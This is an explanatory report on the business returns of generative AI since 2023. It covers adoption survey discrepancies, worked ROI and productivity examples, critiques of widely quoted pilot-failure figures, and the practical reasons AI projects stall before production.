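# Has generative AI paid off for the companies that use it? Evidence since 2023

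## How spending on AI would become profit

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and within a year companies were buying it for their staff. They have spent heavily on it since, expecting it to raise output or lower costs. People still disagree about whether it has. Some surveys show large gains and others almost none, and much of the disagreement arises because people use "return" to mean different things.

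### What companies bought

OpenAI launched a paid version of ChatGPT in February 2023, then released an API and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023). An API lets a company's own programs send requests to a model and receive answers. Companies could use it to build custom tools, such as a search assistant for a law firm's files or a program that writes first drafts of replies to customers. In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a company-wide subscription with added security and administrative controls.

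Microsoft put its assistant, Copilot, inside the office programs that companies already used. It launched at $30 per user per month, after a paid private test with 600 companies (Foley, 2023, *Microsoft to start selling Microsoft 365 Copilot on November 1*). The list price in Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* was still $30 in December 2026, though by then the licence also covered ready-made AI agents, which are generative AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task with little human input. Companies with only the free version of Copilot can also run agents they design themselves, but they pay for those by use.

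### Six separate claims

"The hype is ahead of the reality" could mean that hardly anyone uses AI, or that everyone uses it and nobody earns anything from it. It helps to split the argument into claims that someone could test one at a time:

1. Firms use AI.
2. It works in their daily operations, outside a trial.
3. It speeds up the tasks that people use it for.
4. The speed-up reaches profit, through higher sales or lower spending.
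5. The gain exceeds the cost, including training and setup as well as licences.
6. The gains are big and common enough to show up in the national economy.

Any of these can be true without the next one being true. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that teams in over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), the count covers companies with registered accounts under a corporate email domain. One employee who registered with a work email could therefore get a company counted, and the figure doesn't measure whether anyone's job had changed.

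Companies usually start with a pilot, a limited trial of a tool before they rely on it. If the pilot goes well, the tool moves into production, meaning routine use in the firm's operations. Many pilots never get that far, though the widely quoted "95%" failure figure is usually treated with too little care.

A company can put an AI tool into use and still save little time. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI saves time, but most companies waste the gain, study shows* (2026) describes a study in which nearly half the respondents said they spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work. They may still have saved time if managing the AI and doing the work together take less time than the job used to. But timing only the drafting of a document, and not the instructing and checking, will overstate the saving.

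Executives often complain about the gap between faster tasks and financial gains. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes Brian Elliott of the workplace consulting firm Charter, who thinks that at almost every company, individuals have reported gains while the company as a whole has seen hardly any result. His example is software, where AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Peck also describes a dinner for HR executives where one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value it had created.

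The AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute looked at nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies. *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) reports that just 3% of them came with a financial result, such as cost savings or new revenue. Most of the reported impact was time saved. The 3% probably understates success, since companies choose what to disclose and some projects will have saved money that nobody calculated. A separate figure from the research firm Gartner, also 3%, is the share of organisations, rather than projects, that get cost savings from AI productivity, while 85% plan to spend more (TechSpot, *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings*, 2026).

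Stoller writes that the pizza chain Domino's now spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices and promotions, where it used to pay an outside consulting team thousands of dollars a month. These figures should be treated with some caution because they come from Brainbase Labs, the company that runs the agents. Still, the saving is much easier to judge than most because it comes from a smaller outside bill and doesn't depend on an estimate of what staff time is worth. The sums are also tiny for a company of Domino's size.

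A clear gain for one company may add little to national output. The consultants Domino's stopped paying contribute to output only if they find other work, and sales that one firm takes from a rival do not raise the total. Forecasters have to guess at these effects, and their estimates of the national gain vary widely.

### An invented firm

A hypothetical company has 1,000 office staff and a payroll of $100 million, or $100,000 per person. It buys everyone an AI licence at $30 a month, which costs $360,000 a year. Half the staff use the tool and save 3% of their hours, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. At the company's pay rates, that time is worth $1.5 million a year (500 people × $100,000 × 3%).

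The saved time alone does not increase the firm's profit, because the firm still pays the same salaries. It gains only if it uses that time to sell more work or to avoid hiring someone that year. If it does so with a quarter of the time, it gains $375,000. The licences cost $360,000, which leaves $15,000.

Two hours of training for everyone, at roughly $50 an hour, would cost another $100,000 and turn that surplus into a loss of $85,000. Connecting the tool to the firm's own files and systems would add to the loss.

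The shakiest number here is the quarter. The table changes that share, leaves everything else alone, and ignores training and integration.

| Share of freed time that the firm puts to use | Yearly gain | Gain minus licences | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150,000 | −$210,000 | −58% |
| 25% | $375,000 | $15,000 | 4% |
| 50% | $750,000 | $390,000 | 108% |
| 100% | $1,500,000 | $1,140,000 | 317% |

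The firm breaks even if staff put 24% of the saved hours to use. A manager could easily misjudge that share by ten points in either direction, which is enough to determine whether the purchase makes or loses money. The gain is equally sensitive to the other factors, because it is the product of payroll, the share of staff who use the tool, the share of their hours it saves, and the share of those saved hours put to use. If only a quarter of the staff used the tool instead of half, the gain would halve and the licence bill would stay the same.

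### What the usual measures would show

Return on investment (ROI), the last column of the table, is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. The bottom row shows the ROI if the firm counts every saved hour as money. Two finance directors with identical facts could honestly report 4% and 317%, depending on how they counted the gain. Surveys often leave respondents to define the gain, which is a good reason to distrust any average ROI reported without a definition.

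Earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) is a standard measure of operating profit, which is what a firm has left from its sales after the costs of running the business, before it pays interest and tax. It leaves less room for interpretation, because an hour that nobody puts to use changes neither sales nor costs. But small gains are hard to detect in EBIT. If the invented firm has an EBIT of $20 million, the $15,000 surplus is less than a tenth of 1% of it. Even the $390,000 in the 50% row is only about 2%, which one good or bad month of sales could hide. Timing adds to the difficulty. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off*, from October 2026, describes measurement of the return as "often uncertain, confusing or incomplete", because AI takes time to show a return that a company can demonstrate in its income statement.

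Labour productivity is output per hour worked, though many company studies use sales per employee instead. Official American figures count coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*. If AI frees an hour and the employee spends it idle at work, official labour productivity therefore doesn't change. In the 25% case, if the firm uses the time to avoid hiring, it needs about 0.4% fewer hours for the same work, so its labour productivity is about 0.4% higher. Yet half of its staff could truthfully report in a survey that they save over an hour a week.

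Labour productivity can also rise simply because each worker has more equipment and software to work with, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs together, capital included, and so it separates that effect out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics relates the measures roughly like this:

labour productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share × growth in labour composition)

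The shares are the portions of the value of output that go to capital and to labour, and labour composition is the mix of skills and experience in the workforce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that labour productivity grows by 2% in a year, capital per hour grows by 3%, and capital's share is one third. Capital deepening then accounts for one percentage point of the productivity growth. If labour composition hasn't changed, TFP growth accounts for the other point.

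A country that builds AI data centres fast enough can raise its output per hour without raising its total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much it produces from all its inputs combined. TFP reflects better management and economies of scale as well as technology, because statisticians calculate it as the output growth left over after they subtract the contribution of the inputs they can measure.

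### What current models can do

A company can get a weak return even if the software is capable. Only one of the four numbers used to calculate the hypothetical firm's gain, the 3% of hours saved, depends directly on what the tool can do. The tools have also changed a great deal since companies began buying them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that leading models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At OpenAI, agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but they fail at 75% of the complex coding involved in running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Models are weaker still at judgment. When METR asked them to design new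 evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

AI is improving so fast that research on its use at work quickly goes out of date. In *GDPval* (2026), a test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, the best models of the time were already approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one model that succeeded about half the time at software tasks of around five hours, and a successor about ten weeks later that did so at tasks of around twelve hours. The second estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra's January forecasts already looked much too conservative by March. A workplace trial takes far longer than ten weeks to plan, run and publish,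 so a trial that found small time savings from 2024 tools is weak evidence about what a 2026 tool would save. It is probably better evidence about how many employees use the tool and what a firm does with the hours saved, because those habits change more slowly than the models do.

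## How many firms use AI, and how much

Published estimates of AI use around the end of 2025 run from under 20% to nearly 90%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. Senior executives' answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey implied that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI.

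*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines the Atlanta answers with those of executives in Britain, Germany and Australia. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The paper also cites the consultancy McKinsey's figure of 88% for 2025. The figure was again nearly nine in ten in McKinsey's 2026 survey, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's review of the evidence.

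| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Someone at each firm | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Every firm counts once | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Generative AI for work | Every worker counts once | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Senior executives | AI at the firm | Firms count in proportion to their staff | 78% |
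| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Senior executives | AI at the firm | Average across four countries | 69% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | People at organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Answers count by each country's share of world GDP | Nearly 90% |

### Counting firms and counting workers

Suppose a town has ten firms: nine shops with five workers each, and an insurance company with 455. Only the insurance company uses AI, and 200 of its workers use it themselves. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, 91% of its workers have an employer that uses AI, and 40% of its workers use it themselves.

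In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, while more than half of firms have fewer than five employees. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, whereas the Atlanta figure weights firms by number of employees. This weighting raises the figure because large firms use AI more.

Allen thinks differences in units and samples are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. Weighting seems to explain much less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey answers for November 2025 to January 2026 by employment, which raises the figure from 18% to 32%. The Atlanta survey, which covers the same country at about the same time and uses the same weighting, found 78%. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. The other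 46 must come mostly from the questions, the people who answered them, or which firms agreed to take part.

### A few changed words

The Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023, when 3.7% said they used it (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau originally asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". By early autumn 2025, about 10% said yes.

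In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed its survey question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions". The old question covered production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the first survey with the new wording, 17.3% of firms said they used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results kept by the consultant Kent Applied.

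Some of that jump could have been real growth, because a government shutdown stopped the survey between the two versions, from 1 October to 13 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. But the old figure had been rising by only about four points a year, or a third of a point a month. At that pace, growth during the gap accounts for less than one point of the jump, and the new wording for roughly seven. A chart that joins the two series will show AI use rising by more than two thirds in a few weeks, when firms probably changed very little.

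The effect also differed by industry. Between the old series and the new, the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, compared with 47% in professional services such as law and consulting. A furniture maker whose marketing team writes adverts with ChatGPT could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. A law firm's documents are its product, so more of its use of AI for writing probably counted under the old question.

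The Bureau changed the question again after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). From 19 October, it asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was the new name for AI and a new list of examples. Willison (2026) gives the full text of all three questions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

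This rewording seems to have barely changed the share of firms that answer yes, which was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. However, 13.9% of businesses now answer "do not know", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), compared with 10 to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused this increase.

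The latest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The 24.6% figure is more reliable for measuring growth because the Bureau had asked the same question eleven months earlier, when the figure was 17.3%. That seven-point rise is good evidence that more firms had started using AI, unlike the similar jump caused by the first rewording of the question.

For each size of firm, Willison also averaged the rates from the last six surveys before the renaming. The average was 40.7% at firms with 250 or more employees and 33.5% at those with 100 to 249. It fell to 21.1% at firms with five to nine employees, then rose slightly to 23.3% at the smallest, with one to four. The rate varies about as much by industry as by size. In May 2026 it was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software companies, and about 14% in retail.

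Firms that report using AI may use it for very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about.

### Who answers for the firm

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are the best people to ask. Atlanta Fed staff recruit executives for the survey by telephone, verify their identities and don't pay them, because paid online surveys of executives can attract a large share of impostors. About 70% of the American respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

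Allen points out that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency initiative, which would push the executive figures up. The Census figure may be too low, because whoever fills in the form may not know what other departments are doing. Respondents who answered "do not know" can't explain much of the gap between the Census and executive figures. Even if all of those responses in late 2025 came from firms that used AI, the Census figure would have been about 29%. People who wrongly answer "no" are a bigger worry, because they can't be identified from the results.

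McKinsey's figure is the hardest to apply to ordinary firms, because 36% of its 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Even an organisation of that size may make only modest use of AI when it reports using it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of these large organisations were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

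Two other measures don't rely on surveys. The payments company Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. By that test, 55.9% of the businesses in its data had adopted AI in September 2026, according to Benaich. This leaves out firms that only use free tools and includes those that pay for licences nobody uses. Using annual reports and a stricter test, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) judged in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* that 11% of S&P 500 companies had AI deeply integrated into their business in 2025.

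### Hours of use

In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, including those who used it only occasionally. About 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. In a Gallup survey from mid-2025, 8% used it daily.

In January and February 2026, 43% of workers used AI on the job, and they used it for 5.2% of all American work hours, according to figures the trade publication TechInformed attributes to economists at the St. Louis Fed. That is about two hours per worker in a 40-hour week, counting those who don't use AI. If the 43% work roughly the same hours as other people, they spend about 12% of their work time using AI on average, or a little under five hours a week.

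Executives seem to use AI less than many of their staff do. More than two thirds of executives in the four-country survey use it in a typical week, but their use averages only 1.5 hours. The people who decide which AI tools to buy may therefore have less experience with them than many of the staff who are given them.

These hours measure how long people use AI, not how much time it saves them. Someone who spends five hours with a chatbot may have finished work that used to take ten hours, or only four.

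### What ChatGPT's business customers do with it

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses account records, which don't depend on memory as surveys do. It studies organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI employed or paid all five authors. The main sample for job roles contains 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, all from the sixth month after adoption, so it leaves out any customer that had dropped the product by then. Software sorted the messages by task, and no researcher read them.

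One measure of use is the number of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies count and usually bill by. The number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise produced for customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold among firms that had already joined by June 2025, so those firms account for about half of the growth. This is strong evidence that the average customer keeps using its licences after buying them. It is weaker evidence that customers are getting more work done, because longer answers also take more tokens. Use grew faster in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests a common cause, such as a change in the product.

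Among American public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise adopter had $2.3 billion in revenue and 2,934 employees, while the median company without an account had $210 million in revenue and 424 employees. Adopters also tended to have higher revenue per employee before they adopted. Because of this selection effect, a later comparison would show higher revenue per employee among adopters even if the product did nothing. The comparison is also imperfect because companies without a ChatGPT Enterprise account may well use Copilot or another rival.

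Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT, but among buyers, they used it less per employee. A very large company's licence may cover only some of its staff.

In the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users, and early-career workers and trainees about 7%. But the early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. Chatterji and colleagues did not know how many managers each firm employed, and many users had no job title that they could classify, so the 24% figure is not evidence that managers are more likely than other employees to use AI.

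Engineers and other technical staff were the largest job group reported, but made up only about 11% of users. Finance, marketing and sales staff each accounted for around 4 or 5%. Analysts and marketing staff were among the heaviest users.

In a given week, more than half of users used ChatGPT to write documentation or other technical text, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. They also commonly used it to draft messages, look up facts or get an overview of a topic. People in finance asked more about finance and tax, and engineers did more debugging, but the same few tasks made up much of the messages in every role. Many messages fell outside the largest categories.

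The study has no data on what happened to the text afterwards, the finished work, productivity, or changes in how firms operate. It counts a request for a third rewrite of a bad draft as one message, the same as a request that replaces an afternoon's work.

### Which figure to use

The Census Bureau's survey is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, but readers should check which version of the question a figure comes from. Allen recommends the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI, and treats the Atlanta Fed's 78% as an upper bound on the share who have access to AI tools at work. McKinsey's survey is more useful for very large organisations than for firms in general. The ChatGPT records are much better than any survey for learning what people do with the tool, but they cover only one product and the firms that chose to pay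 for it.

These measures don't show whether AI paid off, because none includes the gains and only Ramp's data include any of the spending. A firm that saves millions with AI and a firm that wastes its licences both count as adopters. In the four-country survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

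## Why many pilots do not reach production

In August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in *MIT report*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. This became the best-known figure on failed AI pilots, although hardly anyone had read its source at the time. Dozens of other outlets repeated it, and it contributed to a fall in technology shares, according to Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who criticised the research in detail in early 2026.

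The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues. They wrote it for Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and designs infrastructure for AI agents. Unlike Fortune, they wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI, but their data support neither claim.

### What the 95% counted

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these samples was random. Companies rarely publicise failed projects, so the 300 initiatives can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Challapally and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and the only reviewer they list, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of the report's four authors.

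The 95% figure seems to come from a chart about task-specific tools, which are software that a company builds or buys for one job, such as checking invoices. The same chart also covers general chatbots like ChatGPT. The last row of the table below was calculated by division.

| Share of organisations that... | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| investigated them | 60% | 80% |
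| ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| implemented them successfully | 5% | 40% |
| succeeded, among those that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

Out of 100 such organisations, 40 never looked into a task-specific tool, 40 investigated one but didn't try it, 15 ran a pilot without success so far, and 5 succeeded. A 95% failure rate counts the 80 organisations that never ran a pilot as failures.

Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the chart doesn't make clear what each percentage is a share of. If the 5% were a share of the organisations that ran pilots, Fortune's headline would be right. But Challapally and colleagues write that the figures are based on individual interviews, which covered 52 organisations. A fifth of those, or about ten, ran pilots, and 5% of ten is half a company. As a share of all 52, 5% is two or three companies, which is at least possible.

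So perhaps three of about ten pilots succeeded. Even if those ten had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 65%. "A quarter" is a better calculation of that rate than "5%", but the evidence for it is hardly stronger.

"Success" also had an unusual meaning. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives had said it caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin, who gives the time limit as six months, thinks this is a very high standard for a new project. A tool that broke even would not meet it, nor would one that was on course to make money the following year. But the evidence required was weak, because a user's or executive's word was enough, without any accounts. Wiblin's claim that a quarter of custom tools rapidly turned a profit is too strong, because a tool could also count if it raised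 productivity without making a profit.

An organisation without a successful task-specific tool may still have earned something from AI. In the same chart, 40% of organisations had successfully implemented a general chatbot, so "95% get zero return" can be true only if nearly all of them got nothing from it. Challapally and colleagues argue that these tools mainly raise individual productivity, not profit. That could well be right, but they did not measure it.

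The most careful early criticism came from Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025). Werbach filled in the online form that NANDA required from anyone who wanted the report, received nothing, and eventually found a copy on LinkedIn. The report had no details about the organisations or the survey. The interviewers' list of questions included one about return on investment, but the report didn't give the answers. Werbach points out that if 95% of people had answered "zero", one would expect the report to include that. NANDA calls its figures "directionally accurate" in a caveat, an odd description of a claim as specific as zero return for 95% of organisations. Werbach asked NANDA to release the data or retract the report, but added that the study's flaws don't show that AI projects succeed.

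Raynovich's own counter-evidence is weaker. It is a database of more than 130 companies that cite gains from AI, which Raynovich admits is a collection of successes. Even at a 5% success rate, 2,600 companies would produce 130 successes.

According to Wiblin, two of the study's writers were MIT researchers building frameworks for AI agents, one was a Microsoft product manager who worked on agents, and one had founded a startup in the same business. They concluded that AI tools were failing because they lacked memory and couldn't learn or adapt, that agent frameworks would fix this, and that NANDA was among the best ways forward. They may sincerely believe this, and it may be true, but readers who took the study for neutral MIT research would have wanted to know what its writers worked on.

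The report is still of some use as a set of interviews from the first half of 2025. It suggests that most of these organisations hadn't yet tried a task-specific tool, and that general chatbots went from pilot to regular use much more easily. That gap between chatbots and task-specific tools is wide enough to take seriously even in a small sample, though the two may not have been judged by the same standard. A firm can use a chatbot the day it buys it, but it usually has to connect a task-specific tool to its own data before the tool can do anything.

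### Staff who use their own accounts

The NANDA report's finding on unofficial use got less attention. Workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without IT approval, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions (Fortune, 2025).

One worker may be enough to put a company in the 90%, as with OpenAI's Fortune 500 figure. When the market research firm S&P Global asked 589 people in late 2024 which AI assistants they had at work, 19% reported having unsanctioned ones. The two results are compatible, because if 19% of workers use unsanctioned tools, almost every company with a hundred staff will have somebody who does.

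A tool being piloted has to compete with whatever staff already use. A manager at a manufacturer told S&P Global that the IT staff kept resisting AI purchases that executives wanted, partly because they saw little benefit over a free product like ChatGPT. If such a company pilots a tool that nobody uses, staff may appear to have rejected AI when they have only rejected that product. Any gains from the free tool won't appear in any project's results. The company also can't see what confidential material its staff are pasting into their own accounts.

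### Other failure figures

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, helped to spread another number, that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND was citing other people's estimates, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear, and didn't measure the rate itself. Its own research consisted of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. All of them had at least five years' experience of building AI or machine learning models, so much of what they described must have happened before ChatGPT existed.

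For *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), S&P Global's 451 Research unit surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024. Respondents whose organisations had AI in production or in proof of concept (an early test of whether an idea works) reported that their organisations abandoned an average of 46% of proof-of-concept projects before production. The share of companies that abandoned most of their projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year.

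The 42% is the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects, not the share of projects that failed or of companies that gave up on AI. A company that goes from abandoning 45% of its projects to abandoning 55% is added to that share, so the jump from 17% to 42% may exaggerate how much the typical company changed. Each answer is also one person's estimate of what happened to all of an organisation's AI projects, including those unrelated to generative AI.

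Among organisations investing in AI, the share that had put generative AI into production also rose over the same year, from 41% to 60%. Abandonment rates and the share of companies with AI in production both rise when companies start many more projects. For example, a company that tries four tools and drops one has an abandonment rate of 25% and three working tools. If it tries twenty the next year and drops ten, its abandonment rate doubles to 50%, but it gains ten working tools.

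The next edition of the survey has lower numbers. S&P Global (2026) reports that organisations had terminated 26% of the AI initiatives they started in the previous 12 months. Among energy and utility companies the figure was 34%, including 9% that they shut down after deployment. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 37% of initiatives across all industries were live and delivering value. The remaining 37% or so had neither been terminated nor reached that stage. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) describes this as a clogged pipeline, with many projects in limited deployment.

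The 46% and 26% abandonment figures measure different things, so they don't show that abandonment fell. The 2024 question was about proof-of-concept projects that never reached production. The later figure also includes tools that failed after launch, but it covers only recent projects. Companies will have started some of these a month or two before the survey and may still drop them.

Most of the Gartner figures that people quote alongside these are forecasts. Gartner (2024) predicted in July 2024 that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. Its later web page, *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, puts the share at 50% or more "by the end of last year". Gartner presents this as a finding but gives no sample or method, and the same page offers Gartner's help in avoiding such failures. The figure is plausible because it is close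 to S&P Global's 46%, but it shouldn't count as independent confirmation until Gartner explains where it came from.

Then in June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. The announcement includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents, but this isn't evidence about cancellations. Gartner's reasons were rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. It also argued that models of the time couldn't pursue complex goals or follow nuanced instructions for long. That last reason is weaker now because models can finish far longer tasks. The other reasons don't depend on the model, and the deadline is still a year away.

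| Figure | Source | What it counts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Challapally and colleagues | Organisations without a successful task-specific tool, most of which never tried one | Probably 52 interviews |
| Over 80% | RAND | AI projects that fail, in other people's estimates | Citation |
| 42% | S&P Global, late 2024 | Companies that abandon most AI projects before production | Survey |
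| 46% | S&P Global, late 2024 | Average share of proof-of-concept projects that a company abandons | Survey |
| 26% | S&P Global, 2026 edition | Projects from the past year that companies stopped, before or after launch | Survey |
| At least 30% | Gartner, July 2024 | Generative AI projects abandoned by the end of 2025 | Forecast |
| At least 50% | Gartner, later page | The same | Stated without a method |
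| Over 40% | Gartner, June 2025 | AI agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | Forecast |

Of these figures, 46% is the best single estimate of how often a proof of concept goes no further, and it describes 2024.

A company can also have AI in production in one department without using it across the business. Between January and April 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue. Only 22% of the organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or taken what Gartner calls an AI-first approach. McKinsey's higher figure of 40% for large organisations counts those scaling agents in a single function.

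### Where projects stop

Suppose an insurer wants a tool that reads emails about claims and drafts replies. A developer exports 500 old emails, runs them through a model, and two weeks later shows managers impressive drafts. Almost all the problems that could stop the project arise after this demonstration.

To answer real customers, an insurer's AI tool has to know what their policies cover. That information may be in a database that another department controls, and many older policies may be stored as scanned paper. Among energy and utility companies that had trouble with data access, 54% told S&P Global that it had materially affected the timing, scope or performance of their AI projects, and 15% said it had halted a project or made it fail. Energy and utility companies have more trouble with data than most, but RAND's interviewees also named a lack of suitable data as a root cause of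 failure, and half of the marketing technology leaders Gartner (2025) surveyed thought their organisations lacked the technical and data readiness for AI agents.

A demonstration can also understate the error rate by leaving out unusual claims. Suppose the tool gets 95% of routine emails right but only 60% of the odd ones, such as one about a claim that involves two policies and a death. If the developer picked routine emails for the demonstration, managers saw an error rate of 5%. If one real email in ten is odd, the error rate in production is 8.5%, and nearly half of the errors fall on the hardest claims, where a mistake probably costs the most. Staff have to check every draft unless they can tell beforehand which ones will be wrong.

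Companies have become warier of such errors even as the models have improved. De Lima and colleagues report that the share of respondents who completely trusted AI models from outside suppliers fell from 24% in 2023 to 16% in 2026, and the share who mostly trusted them fell from 42% to 30%. This may be because many respondents had only seen demonstrations in 2023.

The insurer's drafts also have to get into its claims system. During the pilot, staff can copy and paste them from a separate window, which is manageable for fifty emails a day. At two thousand a day, the tool needs its own connection to the claims software, which may be decades old. Gartner warned in its June 2025 forecast that connecting agents to old systems often disrupts workflows and requires expensive modifications. Running costs also grow with use, so a tool that looked cheap in a pilot may not be cheap in production.

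Using real customers' data and a live connection requires a security review, which a small test on anonymised emails could skip. The reviewers will want to know where the data goes, who can read it, and what happens if a customer's email contains instructions aimed at the model. A manager at a large retailer told S&P Global that the retailer had probably never funded as much due diligence on anything as it did before turning on generative AI. Reviews also need qualified staff. In the late-2024 survey, a fifth of respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused an AI project to be cancelled or fail, and another 32% said it had caused delays, a change of scope or reduced value.

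At this stage, someone has to take responsibility for the tool. An innovation team may have built it, but the claims department will have to deal with its mistakes, and both may lack a budget for updating it when policies change. Companies disagree about who should answer for errors. Among energy and utility companies, 36% mainly hold the internal technical team responsible when an autonomous AI system has unintended results, 26% mainly hold the vendor responsible, and 24% spread responsibility across technical and business teams.

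Trouble between a tool's developers and its intended users can start early. Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail* describes researchers who spent 2019 to 2023 alongside software developers at a multinational fashion company. One of them, Arvind Karunakaran, traces the failures to the very early stages of contact between developers and other employees. RAND's interviewees similarly complained that people misunderstand or miscommunicate which problem the AI should solve. Both accounts mostly concern older kinds of AI, but a better model wouldn't have helped with either problem.

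Finally, the finance director asks what the tool has saved. If nobody recorded how long a reply took before the pilot, or how many replies led to complaints, the company has no baseline to compare with. That baseline is easy to collect before a pilot starts but very hard to reconstruct afterwards. Without it, enthusiastic managers may keep the tool, or the next round of budget cuts may end its use, and neither decision depends much on whether the tool works. The problem is common. In Gartner's 2026 survey, the companies it classed as low performers didn't know the rate of return on 29% of their AI initiatives.

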